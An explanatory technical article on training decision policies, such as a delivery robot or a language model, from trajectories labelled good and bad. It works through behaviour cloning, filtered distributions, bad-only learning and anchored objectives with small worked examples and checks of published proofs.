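# Learning safer policies from trajectories labelled good and bad: what each kind of example can achieve

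## What does it mean to imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones?

Learning from good and bad trajectories is a way to train a system that makes decisions in sequence, such as a robot or a language model. Someone labels records of the system's past behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and a training procedure then makes the acceptable behaviour more likely and the unacceptable behaviour less likely. It draws on imitation learning, in which a system copies examples, and on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm within bounds. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) combined the two in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* and gave a theory of when the trained system improves on the original one.

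### A delivery robot and its logs

Suppose a robot delivers groceries along pavements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) shows one such robot among the autonomous robots already in use. The operator logs every run, and a reviewer marks each run as acceptable or as a violation, for instance because the robot crossed a road on red. At every moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its speed and the colour of the light ahead, and it takes some action, such as driving on or waiting. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A trajectory, written τ, is the complete record of states and actions in one run, from depot to doorstep. The starting policy, π0, is the one the robot uses today and the operator wants to improve.

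A language model fits the same description. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its trajectory is the whole answer.

How likely a trajectory is depends on the policy and on the world together:

P(τ) = p(s0) · π(a0|s0) · p(s1|s0,a0) · π(a1|s1) · p(s2|s1,a1) · …

Only the π factors depend on how the robot chooses its actions. The other factors describe what happens on the street, such as when the light changes or whether a child steps out. Training can change only the robot's choices, so it can make a bad trajectory less likely only by making at least one of the robot's actions in it less likely.

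Two numbers summarise each trajectory. The return, R(τ), adds up the rewards, for example ten points for a delivery minus one point for every ten minutes on the street. The cost, C(τ), adds up a separate penalty for harm, for example one point for each crossing on red. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction, using reward to measure task performance and cost to measure safety. Many papers also multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

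The operator wants a high return without too much harm. In symbols:

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Here E is the average over the trajectories a policy produces, and κ is the cost limit, the highest expected cost the operator will accept. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action). *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy as feasible if its expected cost stays within the limit.

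The limit applies to average cost, so a feasible policy can still produce many bad trajectories. If κ is 0.2 and the robot crosses on red once in every ten runs, its expected cost is 0.1 and its policy is feasible, yet a thousand runs will contain about a hundred violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about the whole framework, which gives statistical safety but does not rule out individual violations.

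Why use labels at all, if return and cost are numbers? Often nobody can write the numbers down. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, give the toxicity of a conversational agent and the hazards of surgical robotics as cases where a cost for every step is hard to specify. The same group, in the earlier *SafeMIL* (2025), noted that people can often collect risky trajectories all the same. A reviewer who could not give a formula for dangerous driving may still know it on sight. The trajectories that pass form the good set, those that fail form the bad set, and the criterion that sorts them is the labelling rule. (In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* it is a pair of thresholds on return plus the cost limit.)

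### Copying, and measuring distance

The simplest way to learn from recorded trajectories is to copy them. Behaviour cloning picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

maximise over π: the average, over recorded trajectories τ, of Σ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the state-action pairs in τ. The logarithm turns the long product above into a sum, and the street's factors drop out because no choice of π affects them. Behaviour cloning thus finds the policy under which the recordings as a whole would have been most probable.

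Behaviour cloning copies faults as faithfully as anything else. Suppose the logs show the robot at a red light 100 times, waiting 90 times and driving on 10 times. If p is the probability of waiting, behaviour cloning maximises 90 log p + 10 log(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. The clone runs one red light in ten, just as the original did. This is why *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) says that a clone's performance depends heavily on the quality of the recorded data, and why Burnwal and colleagues object that ordinary imitation assumes its examples are safe.

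Behaviour cloning has a further blind spot. It scores the policy's actions in the states that appear in the recordings, and pays no attention to which states the policy will get itself into. A robot that takes one wrong turn onto the carriageway spends the rest of the run there, perhaps in situations that no recording covers. The visitation distribution keeps track of this. It measures how often a policy meets each pair of state and action:

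d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor (1 − γ) makes the whole thing sum to one. With γ = 0.9, the first step gets a weight of 0.1, the next 0.09, and so on down. Two policies that differ at a single junction can have very different visitation distributions if a great deal follows from that junction. (Other names for it in the literature are "occupancy measure" and "stationary distribution".)

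To say how far apart two distributions are, most of this work uses the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler):

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose that at a red light the starting policy waits with probability 0.9 and drives with probability 0.1, while a new policy does each with probability 0.5. The divergence of the starting policy from the new one is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two policies agreed. The divergence of the new policy from the starting one is about 0.51, so the order matters, and different papers use different orders.

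If the new policy never drives on red, the first figure becomes infinite, because the starting policy sometimes does. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a procedure that maximises it has no fixed target. Jang, Kim and colleagues warn in *SafeDICE* that a method that simply maximises the divergence from bad behaviour can become unstable.

Many methods also use KL divergence as an anchor to keep the new policy close to the starting one. They subtract a multiple of the divergence between the two policies from whatever they are maximising.

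### Good-only, bad-only and good-plus-bad learning

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham write all three kinds of training as one objective with a dial, λ, between 0 and 1:

maximise over π: λ · (average over the good set of Σ log π(a|s)) − (1 − λ) · (average over the bad set of Σ φ(log π(a|s)))

When λ = 1, the objective uses only the good set and reduces to behaviour cloning, which is good-only learning. When λ = 0, it uses only the bad set, which is bad-only learning. Values in between give good-plus-bad learning. The function φ maps its input to a finite range. Without it, training could increase the score without limit by pushing the probability of a bad action towards zero, since the logarithm of that probability would go towards minus infinity.

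*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar weighted sum, with "accepted" and "rejected" examples in place of good and bad ones. Its objective has an anchor to a reference policy in place of the other objective's φ. The reference policy may be the starting policy or a more recent version of it.

The three kinds of learning require different data. For good-only learning, someone must confirm that every run the policy copies is good, and the runs must cover the situations the robot will meet. If all the good runs took place on dry pavements, the policy has no example to follow on ice. Because such runs are hard to obtain, some methods combine a small set of them with many unlabelled recordings.

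Bad-only methods need no runs certified as good. But a bad run shows one action to avoid in a given situation without showing which alternative to take, so in practice these methods also use other information. *UNIQ* (2024) maximises the distance between the learned policy and an undesired one, and uses a much larger set of unlabelled recordings alongside the bad ones. Jang and colleagues also combine a few labelled violations with many unlabelled runs. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a reference policy as an anchor, so the learned policy moves away from the rejected examples but otherwise stays close to the reference.

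Good-plus-bad learning needs both sets and a decision about how much weight to give each. The sets can differ in size, and their examples need not come in pairs. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way of training language models, requires a preferred and a less preferred answer to the same prompt. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' method can use three good answers and a hundred bad ones to unrelated prompts, which Direct Preference Optimization cannot use.

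Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, also apply the combination to visitation distributions. They minimise KL(d‖dG) − α · KL(d‖dB), where d is the learned policy's distribution, dG is that of the good behaviour and dB is that of the bad. The first term pulls the policy towards the good behaviour, and the second pushes it away from the bad with strength α. They use a small set of good trajectories, a small set of bad ones and a much larger unlabelled set.

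### Why an operator may have only bad labels

Violations leave records that can serve as bad examples. Jang and colleagues mention black-box data from vehicles that have had an accident and toxic messages reported by chatbot users, both of which accumulate separately without anyone setting out to build a data set. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of drivers running red lights.

Good runs produce no comparable signal. One moment can show that a run was bad, but showing that it was good requires checking the whole run for both cost and return. The return matters because a robot that is stuck for an hour may break no traffic rule but still fail at its task. Suppose passers-by notice half of all violations and complain about 30 runs out of 1,000. Another 30 violations then remain among the other 970 runs, and an operator who labels all 970 good will teach the next robot to repeat them.

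Researchers disagree about how to treat the unlabelled runs. Some preference-based methods learn to rank every unlabelled run above every bad one. Jang and colleagues object that such a method will also learn to favour the violations hidden among the unlabelled runs. They instead model these runs as a mixture of preferred and non-preferred behaviour in an unknown proportion. Burnwal and colleagues reply that real runs don't divide so neatly and have costs all along the scale. This seems right for the delivery robot, since a run in which it rolled half a metre past the stop line fits neither category. The two-category model is cruder but useful, because it reduces the problem to estimating one number. Burnwal and colleagues also assume that the unlabelled runs all achieve a high return, and the run that left the robot in the hedge would violate that assumption.

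### Where the training runs come from

On-policy training uses runs that the current policy has just produced. The robot drives, the reviewer labels the run, the policy changes, and the robot drives again. Gammelli and colleagues describe these methods as generally simpler and more reliable than the alternative.

Off-policy training uses runs from an older policy or a different one, such as a person steering by remote control, so old logs remain useful. The basic difficulty, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that the new policy may choose an action in a state where the data contain no example of it.

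Offline training is the extreme case of off-policy learning: the recordings are fixed, and the robot makes no new runs until training is over. Off-policy methods often keep collecting data as they learn, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "offline" only for methods that never do.

The choice matters for safety because a robot that makes new runs to learn may commit new violations in the process.

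### Three meanings of "better"

The new policy could be better than π0 by being safer (having a lower expected cost), by having a higher expected return, or both. Some invented figures for the delivery robot show how much a policy can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost | Better than the starting policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 8 | 0.3 | – |
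| Never leaves the depot | 0 | 0 | Safer only |
| Crosses on red to save time | 9 | 0.5 | Higher return only |
| Picks routes with fewer crossings | 8.5 | 0.25 | Both |

The depot policy shows why being safer isn't enough. Improving on the starting policy also differs from being feasible, which means staying within the cost limit. If the limit is 0.2, the route-picking policy in the last row beats the starting policy on both counts but is still infeasible. If the robot had started from an expected cost of 0.1, a new policy at 0.15 would be feasible but less safe than the starting policy.

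Textbooks also define "better" more strictly. Gammelli and colleagues call one policy better than or equal to another if its value, the expected return from a given state onward, is at least as high in every state. A policy that does better than another on flat streets but worse on hills doesn't meet this definition, however good its average. Most of the work on good and bad trajectories compares averages instead.

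Authors do not always say which sense they mean, and some use several. The theoretical part of Hoang, Mai and Varakantham's paper has one proposition about higher return within the cost limit, another about higher return together with lower cost, and others about feasibility alone. Claims that seem to conflict can therefore both be true, as when one team reports that learning from bad examples works because violations fell, and another reports that it fails because the return did not rise.

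With language models, the distinction between safety and usefulness can be hard to see. Abdolmaleki and colleagues maximise a single number, the probability that an outcome counts as preferred. Whether a higher probability means a safer model, a more useful one or both depends entirely on the criteria that people or programs used to assign the labels.

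## When does learning from both kinds improve on the starting policy?

Hoang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on good and bad trajectories yields a policy with a higher expected return and a lower expected cost than the starting policy π0. They first find the policy that maximises the good-plus-bad cloning objective, then compare it with π0.

### The objective, term by term

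Let P0(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the starting policy, and P(τ) its probability under the policy in training. The objective, in the form that the proof uses, is

maximise over π: λ · Σ_good P0(τ) log P(τ) − (1 − λ) · Σ_bad P0(τ) φ(log P(τ))

The first sum is behaviour cloning on the good trajectories, the second penalises the bad ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Each trajectory counts in proportion to P0(τ), its probability under the starting policy, because that policy produced the logs.

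The increasing function φ keeps the bad term finite. A simple choice is φ(u) = e^u, which turns the logarithm back into a probability. Cutting a bad trajectory's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 then reduces the bad term by 0.09, and cutting it again to 0.001 reduces the term by only 0.009. With the logarithm alone, each tenfold cut would reduce the term by 2.3, however rare the trajectory had already become.

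The same difficulty comes up with language models. The main challenge for *RIFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on answers of mixed quality, is to use the negative answers without making training unstable. A cruder remedy is to delete the negative examples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective then has an upper limit, which makes training stable.

### Why the optimum is the filtered distribution

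The filtered distribution is the starting policy's distribution over trajectories with the bad ones removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. By Lemma 1 of Hoang and colleagues' paper, a policy that produces exactly this distribution, if there is one, maximises the objective for every λ above zero. To prove this, we first assume that the reviewer has labelled every trajectory either good or bad. The filtered distribution is then q(τ) = P0(τ) / P0(good) for a good trajectory and q(τ) = 0 for a bad one.

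1. The good term is a constant multiple of Σ q(τ) log P(τ). This sum equals Σ q(τ) log q(τ) − KL(q‖P). Training cannot change the first part, and the KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when P = q. So the good term is highest when the policy produces q.
2. Since φ is increasing, φ(log P(τ)) is lowest when P(τ) = 0. The filtered distribution gives every bad trajectory probability zero, so it also gives the bad term its best possible value.
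3. A policy that does best on both terms separately also does best on any weighted sum of them.

(Hoang and colleagues prove the first step with Lagrange multipliers, which takes longer and gives the same answer.)

The optimum does not depend on the weight λ as long as λ is above zero. Setting λ to 0.01 rather than 0.99 may change only the path that training takes. The result fails only at λ = 0, because then nothing determines how the policy should divide its probability among the remaining trajectories.

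The lemma describes whole trajectories, but a policy chooses one action at a time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the rule for single actions:

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) × (chance of a good run after taking a in s) / (chance of a good run from s)

Both chances are for runs in which the starting policy makes all the later choices. An action that leads to good runs more often than average becomes more likely, and the probability of an action that always ends badly falls to zero.

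Some researchers aim for the filtered distribution. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train a language model to prove theorems by removing its incorrect answers while preserving the relative odds of the correct ones. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning instead concentrates probability on a few correct answers.

### How large the gain is

Let b be the probability that the starting policy produces a bad trajectory. Its mean return is a weighted average of the two groups:

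mean return = b × (mean return of the bad) + (1 − b) × (mean return of the good)

The filtered policy produces only the good trajectories, in their old proportions, so its expected return is the mean return of the good. Rearranging gives

gain = b × (mean return − mean return of the bad) / (1 − b)

This is Proposition 1 in a more readable form. The gain depends on how common the bad trajectories are and on how far their returns fall below the average. If a delivery robot averages 8 points, and a tenth of its runs are bad and average 5, filtering adds 0.1 × 3 / 0.9, or about 0.33 points. (The paper's main text prints a sum over all trajectories in this formula, which would always come to zero. The appendix has the correct sum, over the bad ones.)

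The same algebra works for cost. Expected cost falls by b × (mean cost of the bad − mean cost) / (1 − b).

Hoang and colleagues choose the bad set so that deleting it makes neither return nor cost worse. In Proposition 1, they count a trajectory as bad if its return is no higher than the starting policy's average and its cost is above the limit. The first condition ensures that the expected return cannot fall. The starting policy is feasible by assumption, so its average cost is within the limit. Every deleted trajectory therefore costs more than the average, and the expected cost cannot rise. They state only that the new policy is feasible, but their proof also implies that the expected cost falls whenever there is something to delete.

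The conditions are stricter than necessary, because the formula requires only that the average return of the bad trajectories be below the overall average. A few of them can have high returns if the others' returns are low enough. But if the violations generally have above-average returns, as when a robot saves time by crossing on red, deleting them lowers the average return.

### The six-state example

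Hoang and colleagues illustrate the result with a deterministic environment of six states, s0 to s5. From s0 the policy moves to s1 or s2 with probability 1/2 each. From s1 it moves to s2, s3 or s4 with probability 1/3 each. States s2, s3 and s4 all lead to s5, where the trajectory ends. The rewards for s0 to s5 are 0, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 0, and the paper's table gives their costs as 0, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 0. There are four possible trajectories.

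| Trajectory | Return | Cost | Probability under π0 | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, s1, s3, s5 | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| s0, s1, s4, s5 | 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| s0, s1, s2, s5 | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| s0, s2, s5 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The starting policy's expected return is (3 + 4 + 5)/6 + 3/2 = 3.5. Only the run through s3 is bad, since its return of 3 is below 3.5 and its cost of 4 is over the limit. The direct run through s2 also returns 3, but its cost is within the limit, so it counts as good.

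Deleting the bad run leaves a total probability of 5/6, and dividing the remaining probabilities by 5/6 gives the last column. A policy can produce these probabilities by going from s0 to s1 with probability 2/5, and from s1 to s2 or s4 with probability 1/2 each. The new expected return is 4/5 + 5/5 + 9/5 = 3.6, up from 3.5. The formula gives the same increase, (1/6) × (3.5 − 3) / (5/6) = 0.1.

The expected costs in the paper's text, 2 before filtering and 1.6 after it, do not match the printed table, which gives (4 + 2 + 2)/6 + 1/2 = 1.83 before and 2/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 1.4 after. The figures in the text are correct if s4 costs 2 instead of 1, so the table probably contains a misprint. The expected cost falls either way, so the conclusion stands.

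Russo proves an identity that lets an operator estimate this kind of gain without any new runs. At each state, the relative rise in the chance of a good run, with the starting policy making all later choices, equals the χ² divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved there. A small change in the policy therefore brings only a small improvement. The divergence is the average of the squared percentage changes in the actions' probabilities, weighted by how often the starting policy chooses each action. At s1 the three changes are −100%, +50% and +50%, which gives (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5. This matches the rise in the chance of a good run from s1, which goes up by half, from 2/3 to 1.

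A gain of 0.1 is small when the best trajectory earns 5. Filtering removes the worst behaviour but doesn't favour the better runs among those that remain, so the mediocre direct run becomes more common, making up 60% of all runs. Filtering again with the same labels changes nothing, since no bad trajectories remain.

Further progress needs labels or weights that still distinguish better from worse. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyse a repeated update that multiplies each action's probability by its expected return and rescales. They prove that under mild conditions it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. In this example, that policy would always go through s1 and s2, for a return of 5. Their result covers only reward, with no cost limit. As with a single round of filtering,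 an action that the starting policy never takes stays at probability zero.

### Where φ goes matters

The objective in the main text of Hoang and colleagues' paper applies φ to each action's log-probability separately and sums the results, but the proof applies φ once, to the log-probability of the whole trajectory. Lemma 1 holds only for the version in the proof.

The six-state world shows the difference, though the paper does not include this check. I used φ(u) = e^u and weighted each trajectory by P0(τ), as the proof does, with p as the probability of going from s0 to s1. Both versions reduce the probability of the step from s1 to s3 to zero. But the step-by-step version also penalises the move from s0 to s1 because it occurs in the bad trajectory, even though it is the only way to reach the two best ones. With λ = 1/2, the best p is 0.354 instead of the 0.4 given by Lemma 1, and the expected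 return is 3.53 instead of 3.6. When λ is below 0.4, the step-by-step version puts so much weight on the bad set that the expected return drops below the starting policy's 3.5, though the expected cost keeps falling.

### With enough data the bad set adds nothing

The first step of the proof never mentions the bad term. Maximising the good term on its own already gives the filtered distribution, and the filtered distribution already gives bad trajectories a probability of zero. Good-only cloning therefore has the same optimum as good-plus-bad cloning. Hoang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they present the theory as a case for learning from both sets, but it follows directly from their lemma. An operator with unlimited logs and a sufficiently flexible policy could throw away every recorded violation and lose nothing. (The reviewer would still have to recognise the violations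 in order to keep them out of the good set.)

The reason is that the two sets carry overlapping information. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, a method for training language models on mathematics, write the starting policy as a mixture:

starting policy = (share of good) × (good part) + (share of bad) × (bad part)

Anyone who knows the starting policy, the shares and one of the parts can work out the other part by subtraction.

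Unlabelled trajectories change the optimum but not the equivalence. Hoang and colleagues' general labelling rule uses two return thresholds, and safe trajectories with returns between them get no label. The good term is highest when all the probability is on good trajectories, so at the optimum both unlabelled and bad trajectories have zero probability. If the direct run in the six-state world had no label, cloning the other two good runs would give an expected return of 4.5 and an expected cost of 2. The gain in return would be much larger than 0.1, but the expected cost would be above the starting policy's 1.83. Proposition 1 would not apply, because it assumes that only bad trajectories lose all their probability.

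### What the bad set adds when data are few

Logs are always limited, and a policy that fits the good set closely but imperfectly can still behave badly. Russo shows that, in a world without random outcomes, if the fitted policy's cloning loss exceeds the best achievable loss by Δ, the fraction of its runs that are bad is at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 looks negligible on a training curve, but in the worst case it allows bad trajectories in 10% of runs.

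Bad examples help here because they distinguish bad actions from good ones that a small good set happens to omit. Suppose that, for the earlier choice at s1, the logs contain one good run through s4 and none through s2. The policy holds a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, as most neural networks do, and each action starts with probability 1/3. One training step on the good run raises the score of s4 by 2/3 of a unit and lowers the scores of s2 and s3 by 1/3 each. This step reduces the probability of the best route, through s2, by as much as that of the bad route, through s3.

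If we now add one bad run through s3 and ignore φ, a step on that run lowers the score of s3 by 2/3 and raises the other two scores by 1/3 each. Over both steps, the score of s4 rises by one unit, the score of s3 falls by one, and the score of s2 doesn't change. Including φ would shrink the second step without changing its direction. With more data, the good set would also contain runs through s2, and good-only cloning would solve the problem without bad runs.

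Experiments with language models fit this account. Chen and colleagues compare their method, which also trains on wrong answers, with rejection fine-tuning, a good-only method in which a model answers questions, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Their method gave significantly better results in mathematics, on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and closed much of the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Both methods have the same target in each round, the good part of the current model, so the difference must come from how well each one approaches it with a finite sample and a limited number of steps.

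*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during one critical phase of training, each additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as each additional positive one. This ratio applies only to that phase. The most useful negatives were near misses, answers that sound plausible but are wrong. This makes sense if bad examples work by separating options that the good set does not distinguish.

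Learning from both kinds should help most on hard problems, where the starting policy seldom succeeds and so produces few good examples and many bad ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes having so few examples left on these problems as the main drawback of leaving out the bad ones.

### When no policy fits the filtered distribution

Lemma 1 assumes that some policy produces the filtered distribution. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no such policy, because of how the environment works or how the bad set is structured. They suggest that a policy will still move towards the optimum if it avoids actions that are more frequent in bad trajectories than in good ones. A small example, not taken from any paper, shows what can go wrong.

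A robot makes two choices in a run, and takes a risk with probability 1/2 each time. A run is bad if the robot takes a risk both times. The state does not record the first choice, so at the second choice the robot cannot tell whether it has already taken a risk.

The four possible runs (risky–risky, risky–safe, safe–risky and safe–safe) each have probability 1/4. Filtering removes the first and gives the other three probability 1/3 each. The robot takes a risk on the first choice in one of these three runs, and on the second choice in another. Cloning therefore gives a policy that takes a risk with probability 1/3 at each choice. Since the two choices are independent, the robot still takes both risks in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of its runs, so the probability of the bad outcome falls from 25% to about 11%. To reach the lemma's zero, the robot would have to take a risk on the second choice only if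 it had not taken one on the first, which a policy without memory cannot do.

Good-only cloning still can never make good trajectories less common, as long as the starting policy is among the policies it can choose from and the fit is exact. The clone minimises KL(q‖P), where q is the filtered distribution. This divergence is log(1/P0(good)) for the starting policy, so it is no larger for the clone. For any policy that produces good trajectories with probability g, the divergence is at least log(1/g), because q puts all its weight on good trajectories. The clone's g is therefore at least P0(good). In the example, the probability of a good trajectory rises from 3/4 to 8/9.

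This argument treats cloning as maximising a lower bound on the probability of success. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly describes supervised fine-tuning as a stable but loose lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The gap between the bound and the true probability of success closes if and only if the policy can match the filtered distribution.

The return has no such guarantee. Suppose a run with one risk earns 10 points, a run with none earns 0 because the robot arrives too late, and a run with two earns 4. The starting policy averages 6, so the bad run is below average, as Proposition 1 requires.

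| Policy | Chance of a risk at each choice | Bad runs | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 25% | 6.0 |
| Filtered distribution (needs memory) | depends on the first choice | 0% | 6.7 |
| Good-only cloning, no memory | 0.33 | 11% | 4.9 |
| Good-plus-bad, no memory, λ = 0.5 | 0.31 | 9.7% | 4.7 |
| Good-plus-bad, no memory, λ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 4.8% | 3.6 |

The last two rows use φ(u) = e^u on whole trajectories. With memory, filtering would raise the return to 6.7. Without memory, cloning the good set lowers the return to 4.9, because the robot becomes more cautious everywhere and often takes no risk at all. Proposition 1's conclusion that the return rises therefore doesn't hold here, even though the bad set meets every condition.

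The bad set and λ both matter again here, because no available policy does best on both terms. Putting more weight on the bad trajectories cuts the rate of bad runs below what good-only cloning achieves, but it also lowers the return further. An operator who cares mostly about safety might accept that trade-off.

The remedy is to put the missing information into the state. Russo notes that, in general, the state may have to contain the whole history, and that transformers, the networks behind most language models, make this practical. A robot that remembers its first choice can take a risk on that choice with probability 1/3. On its second choice, it always plays safe if it has already taken a risk, and otherwise tosses a coin. Each of the three good runs then has probability 1/3, as the lemma requires. A language model already has this kind of memory, because its state is all the text so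 far. But it must still recognise, partway through an answer, that the answer is heading for a bad label, and it may fail to do so in a long proof with a subtle error on the second line.

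## Why can learning from bad trajectories alone leave a policy no better?

When λ is zero, training only minimises the bad term of the objective:

Σ_bad P0(τ) φ(log P(τ))

As in Lemma 1, this is smallest when the policy never produces a bad trajectory. Hoang and colleagues conclude in Lemma 2 that every policy that gives all bad trajectories zero probability is optimal. (The inequality in their proof is printed backwards, but the lemma is correct.) A delivery robot trained only on recordings of red-light crossings can reach the optimum by waiting for green or by never leaving the depot, and both policies have the same objective value.

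### The paper's counterexample

Hoang and colleagues use a small example to show that the optimal policy learned from bad trajectories alone can earn less reward than the starting policy. From s0 the policy moves to s1, s2 or s3, each of which leads straight to the end. The cost limit is 2. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the filtered distribution for comparison.

| Route | Return | Cost | Starting policy | A bad-only optimum | Filtered distribution |
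|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through s1 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Through s2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Through s3 | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Expected return | | | 5.8 | 4 | 6.75 |
| Expected cost | | | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

(The paper prints the starting policy's expected return as 5.6, but the figures give 0.4 + 0.6 + 4.8 = 5.8. The argument works with either number.)

Only the route through s1 is bad, since its return is below average and its cost is over the limit. Learning from bad trajectories alone removes that route but doesn't determine how the policy divides its probability between s2 and s3. If q is the probability of s3, the expected return is 3 + 5q, which ranges from 3 to 8. Any q below 0.56 gives a worse return than the starting policy.

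A q of 1 would give a return of 8, which is higher than even the filtered distribution's. The example therefore shows that better and worse optima score equally on the objective, not that learning from bad trajectories alone makes policies worse. Proposition 2 is accordingly limited to the claim that the return need not rise.

### Safety can fall too

Proposition 2 also states that the bad-only optimum is feasible. The proof omits this part, which is false as stated. It happens to hold in the paper's example because both remaining routes cost 1. The following variant, which is not from the paper, keeps the returns and the limit of 2 but changes the cost of s3 and the starting probabilities.

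| Route | Return | Cost | Starting policy | A bad-only optimum | Filtered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through s1 | 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Through s2 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Through s3 | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Expected return | | | 3.4 | 8 | 3.56 |
| Expected cost | | | 1.7 | 4 | 1.33 |

The starting policy is feasible, as the proposition requires. Trajectories through s3 exceed the cost limit, but they are not labelled bad, because the labelling rule also requires a return no higher than average and theirs is far higher. A policy that always goes through s3 therefore avoids every bad trajectory and is optimal for λ = 0, even though its expected cost is twice the limit.

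The return rises in this example, but with one more route, return and safety can both get worse. Suppose s2 returns 0 instead of 3, and a fourth route returns 5 at no cost. The starting policy takes the fourth route 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, for an expected return of 4.5 and an expected cost of 1. The route through s1 is still the only bad one. An even split between s2 and s3 is a bad-only optimum, but it lowers the expected return to 4 and raises the expected cost to 2.5.

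In general, learning from bad trajectories alone guarantees only what is true of every trajectory outside the bad set, because the policy could end up producing just the worst of these. If the bad set contained every trajectory over the cost limit, every policy that is optimal for bad-only learning would stay within the limit. The filtered distribution can meet the limit with a less complete bad set, because it keeps the remaining trajectories in their original proportions.

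### Which optimum training reaches

Something other than the data must determine which optimum training reaches. Suppose again that the policy holds a score for each route and converts the scores into probabilities. A small gradient step away from s1 lowers its score and raises the other routes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the more likely of the remaining routes becomes even more likely relative to the rest.

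In the paper's example this would help, because the policy already prefers s3, the best route. In the variant with three routes, the policy prefers s2. By the time training has cut the probability of s1 from 10% to 1%, the probability of s3 has fallen from 10% to about 4%, and the expected return has dropped from 3.4 to about 3.2. The choice of φ affects only how fast this happens, because there is just one bad route. If training continues, the policy approaches always taking s2, which earns 3.

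So gradient training from this starting point would find a safe policy that earns less than the original, not the unsafe policy that always goes through s3. In a large neural network the scores share parameters, so lowering one can change the others in ways that are much harder to predict.

### Choosing the nearest policy that avoids the bad set

A natural way to break the tie is to ask for the optimum closest to the starting policy:

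minimise KL(P‖P0) subject to P(bad) = 0

The solution is the filtered distribution q. As before, let b be the probability that the starting policy produces a bad trajectory. On the good trajectories P0(τ) = (1 − b) · q(τ), so for any policy that avoids the bad set

KL(P‖P0) = KL(P‖q) + log(1/(1 − b))

The last term is a constant, and KL(P‖q) is zero only when P = q. In the paper's example, the filtered distribution diverges from the starting policy by 0.22, while the optimum that earns 4 diverges by 0.89.

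The reverse divergence, KL(P0‖P), could not rank the optima at all, because it is infinite for every policy that avoids the bad set.

A penalty can replace the strict condition. Each bad trajectory gets a reward of −1, every other trajectory gets 0, and we maximise the expected reward minus w · KL(P‖P0). According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the unique solution to a problem of this form multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/w) and rescales. The probability of each bad trajectory is therefore multiplied by e^(−1/w) before rescaling, and the good ones keep their relative proportions. If 20% of trajectories are bad at the start, 8.4% are bad in the solution for w = 1, and 0.17% for w = 0.2. As w approaches zero, the solution approaches the filtered distribution.

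This version has an optimum at every positive w. But the expected reward is an average over the new policy's own trajectories, so the operator has to either run the new policy or reweight old logs to estimate it.

### An anchored objective for recorded failures

Abdolmaleki and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, found an objective that works directly on examples from the starting policy. They call the method PMPO, for preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, after an earlier algorithm called MPO. The derivation starts from good-only cloning and removes the good examples from it. In the notation for whole trajectories:

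1. Good-only cloning maximises Σ q(τ) log P(τ).
2. The good trajectories are all the trajectories minus the bad ones, so (1 − b) Σ q(τ) log P(τ) = Σ_all P0(τ) log P(τ) − Σ_bad P0(τ) log P(τ).
3. The sum over all trajectories equals −KL(P0‖P) plus a constant that training cannot change.
4. Dividing by b turns the sum over bad trajectories into an average.

The result is

maximise over π: −(average over the bad set of log P(τ)) − β · KL(P0‖P), with β = 1/b

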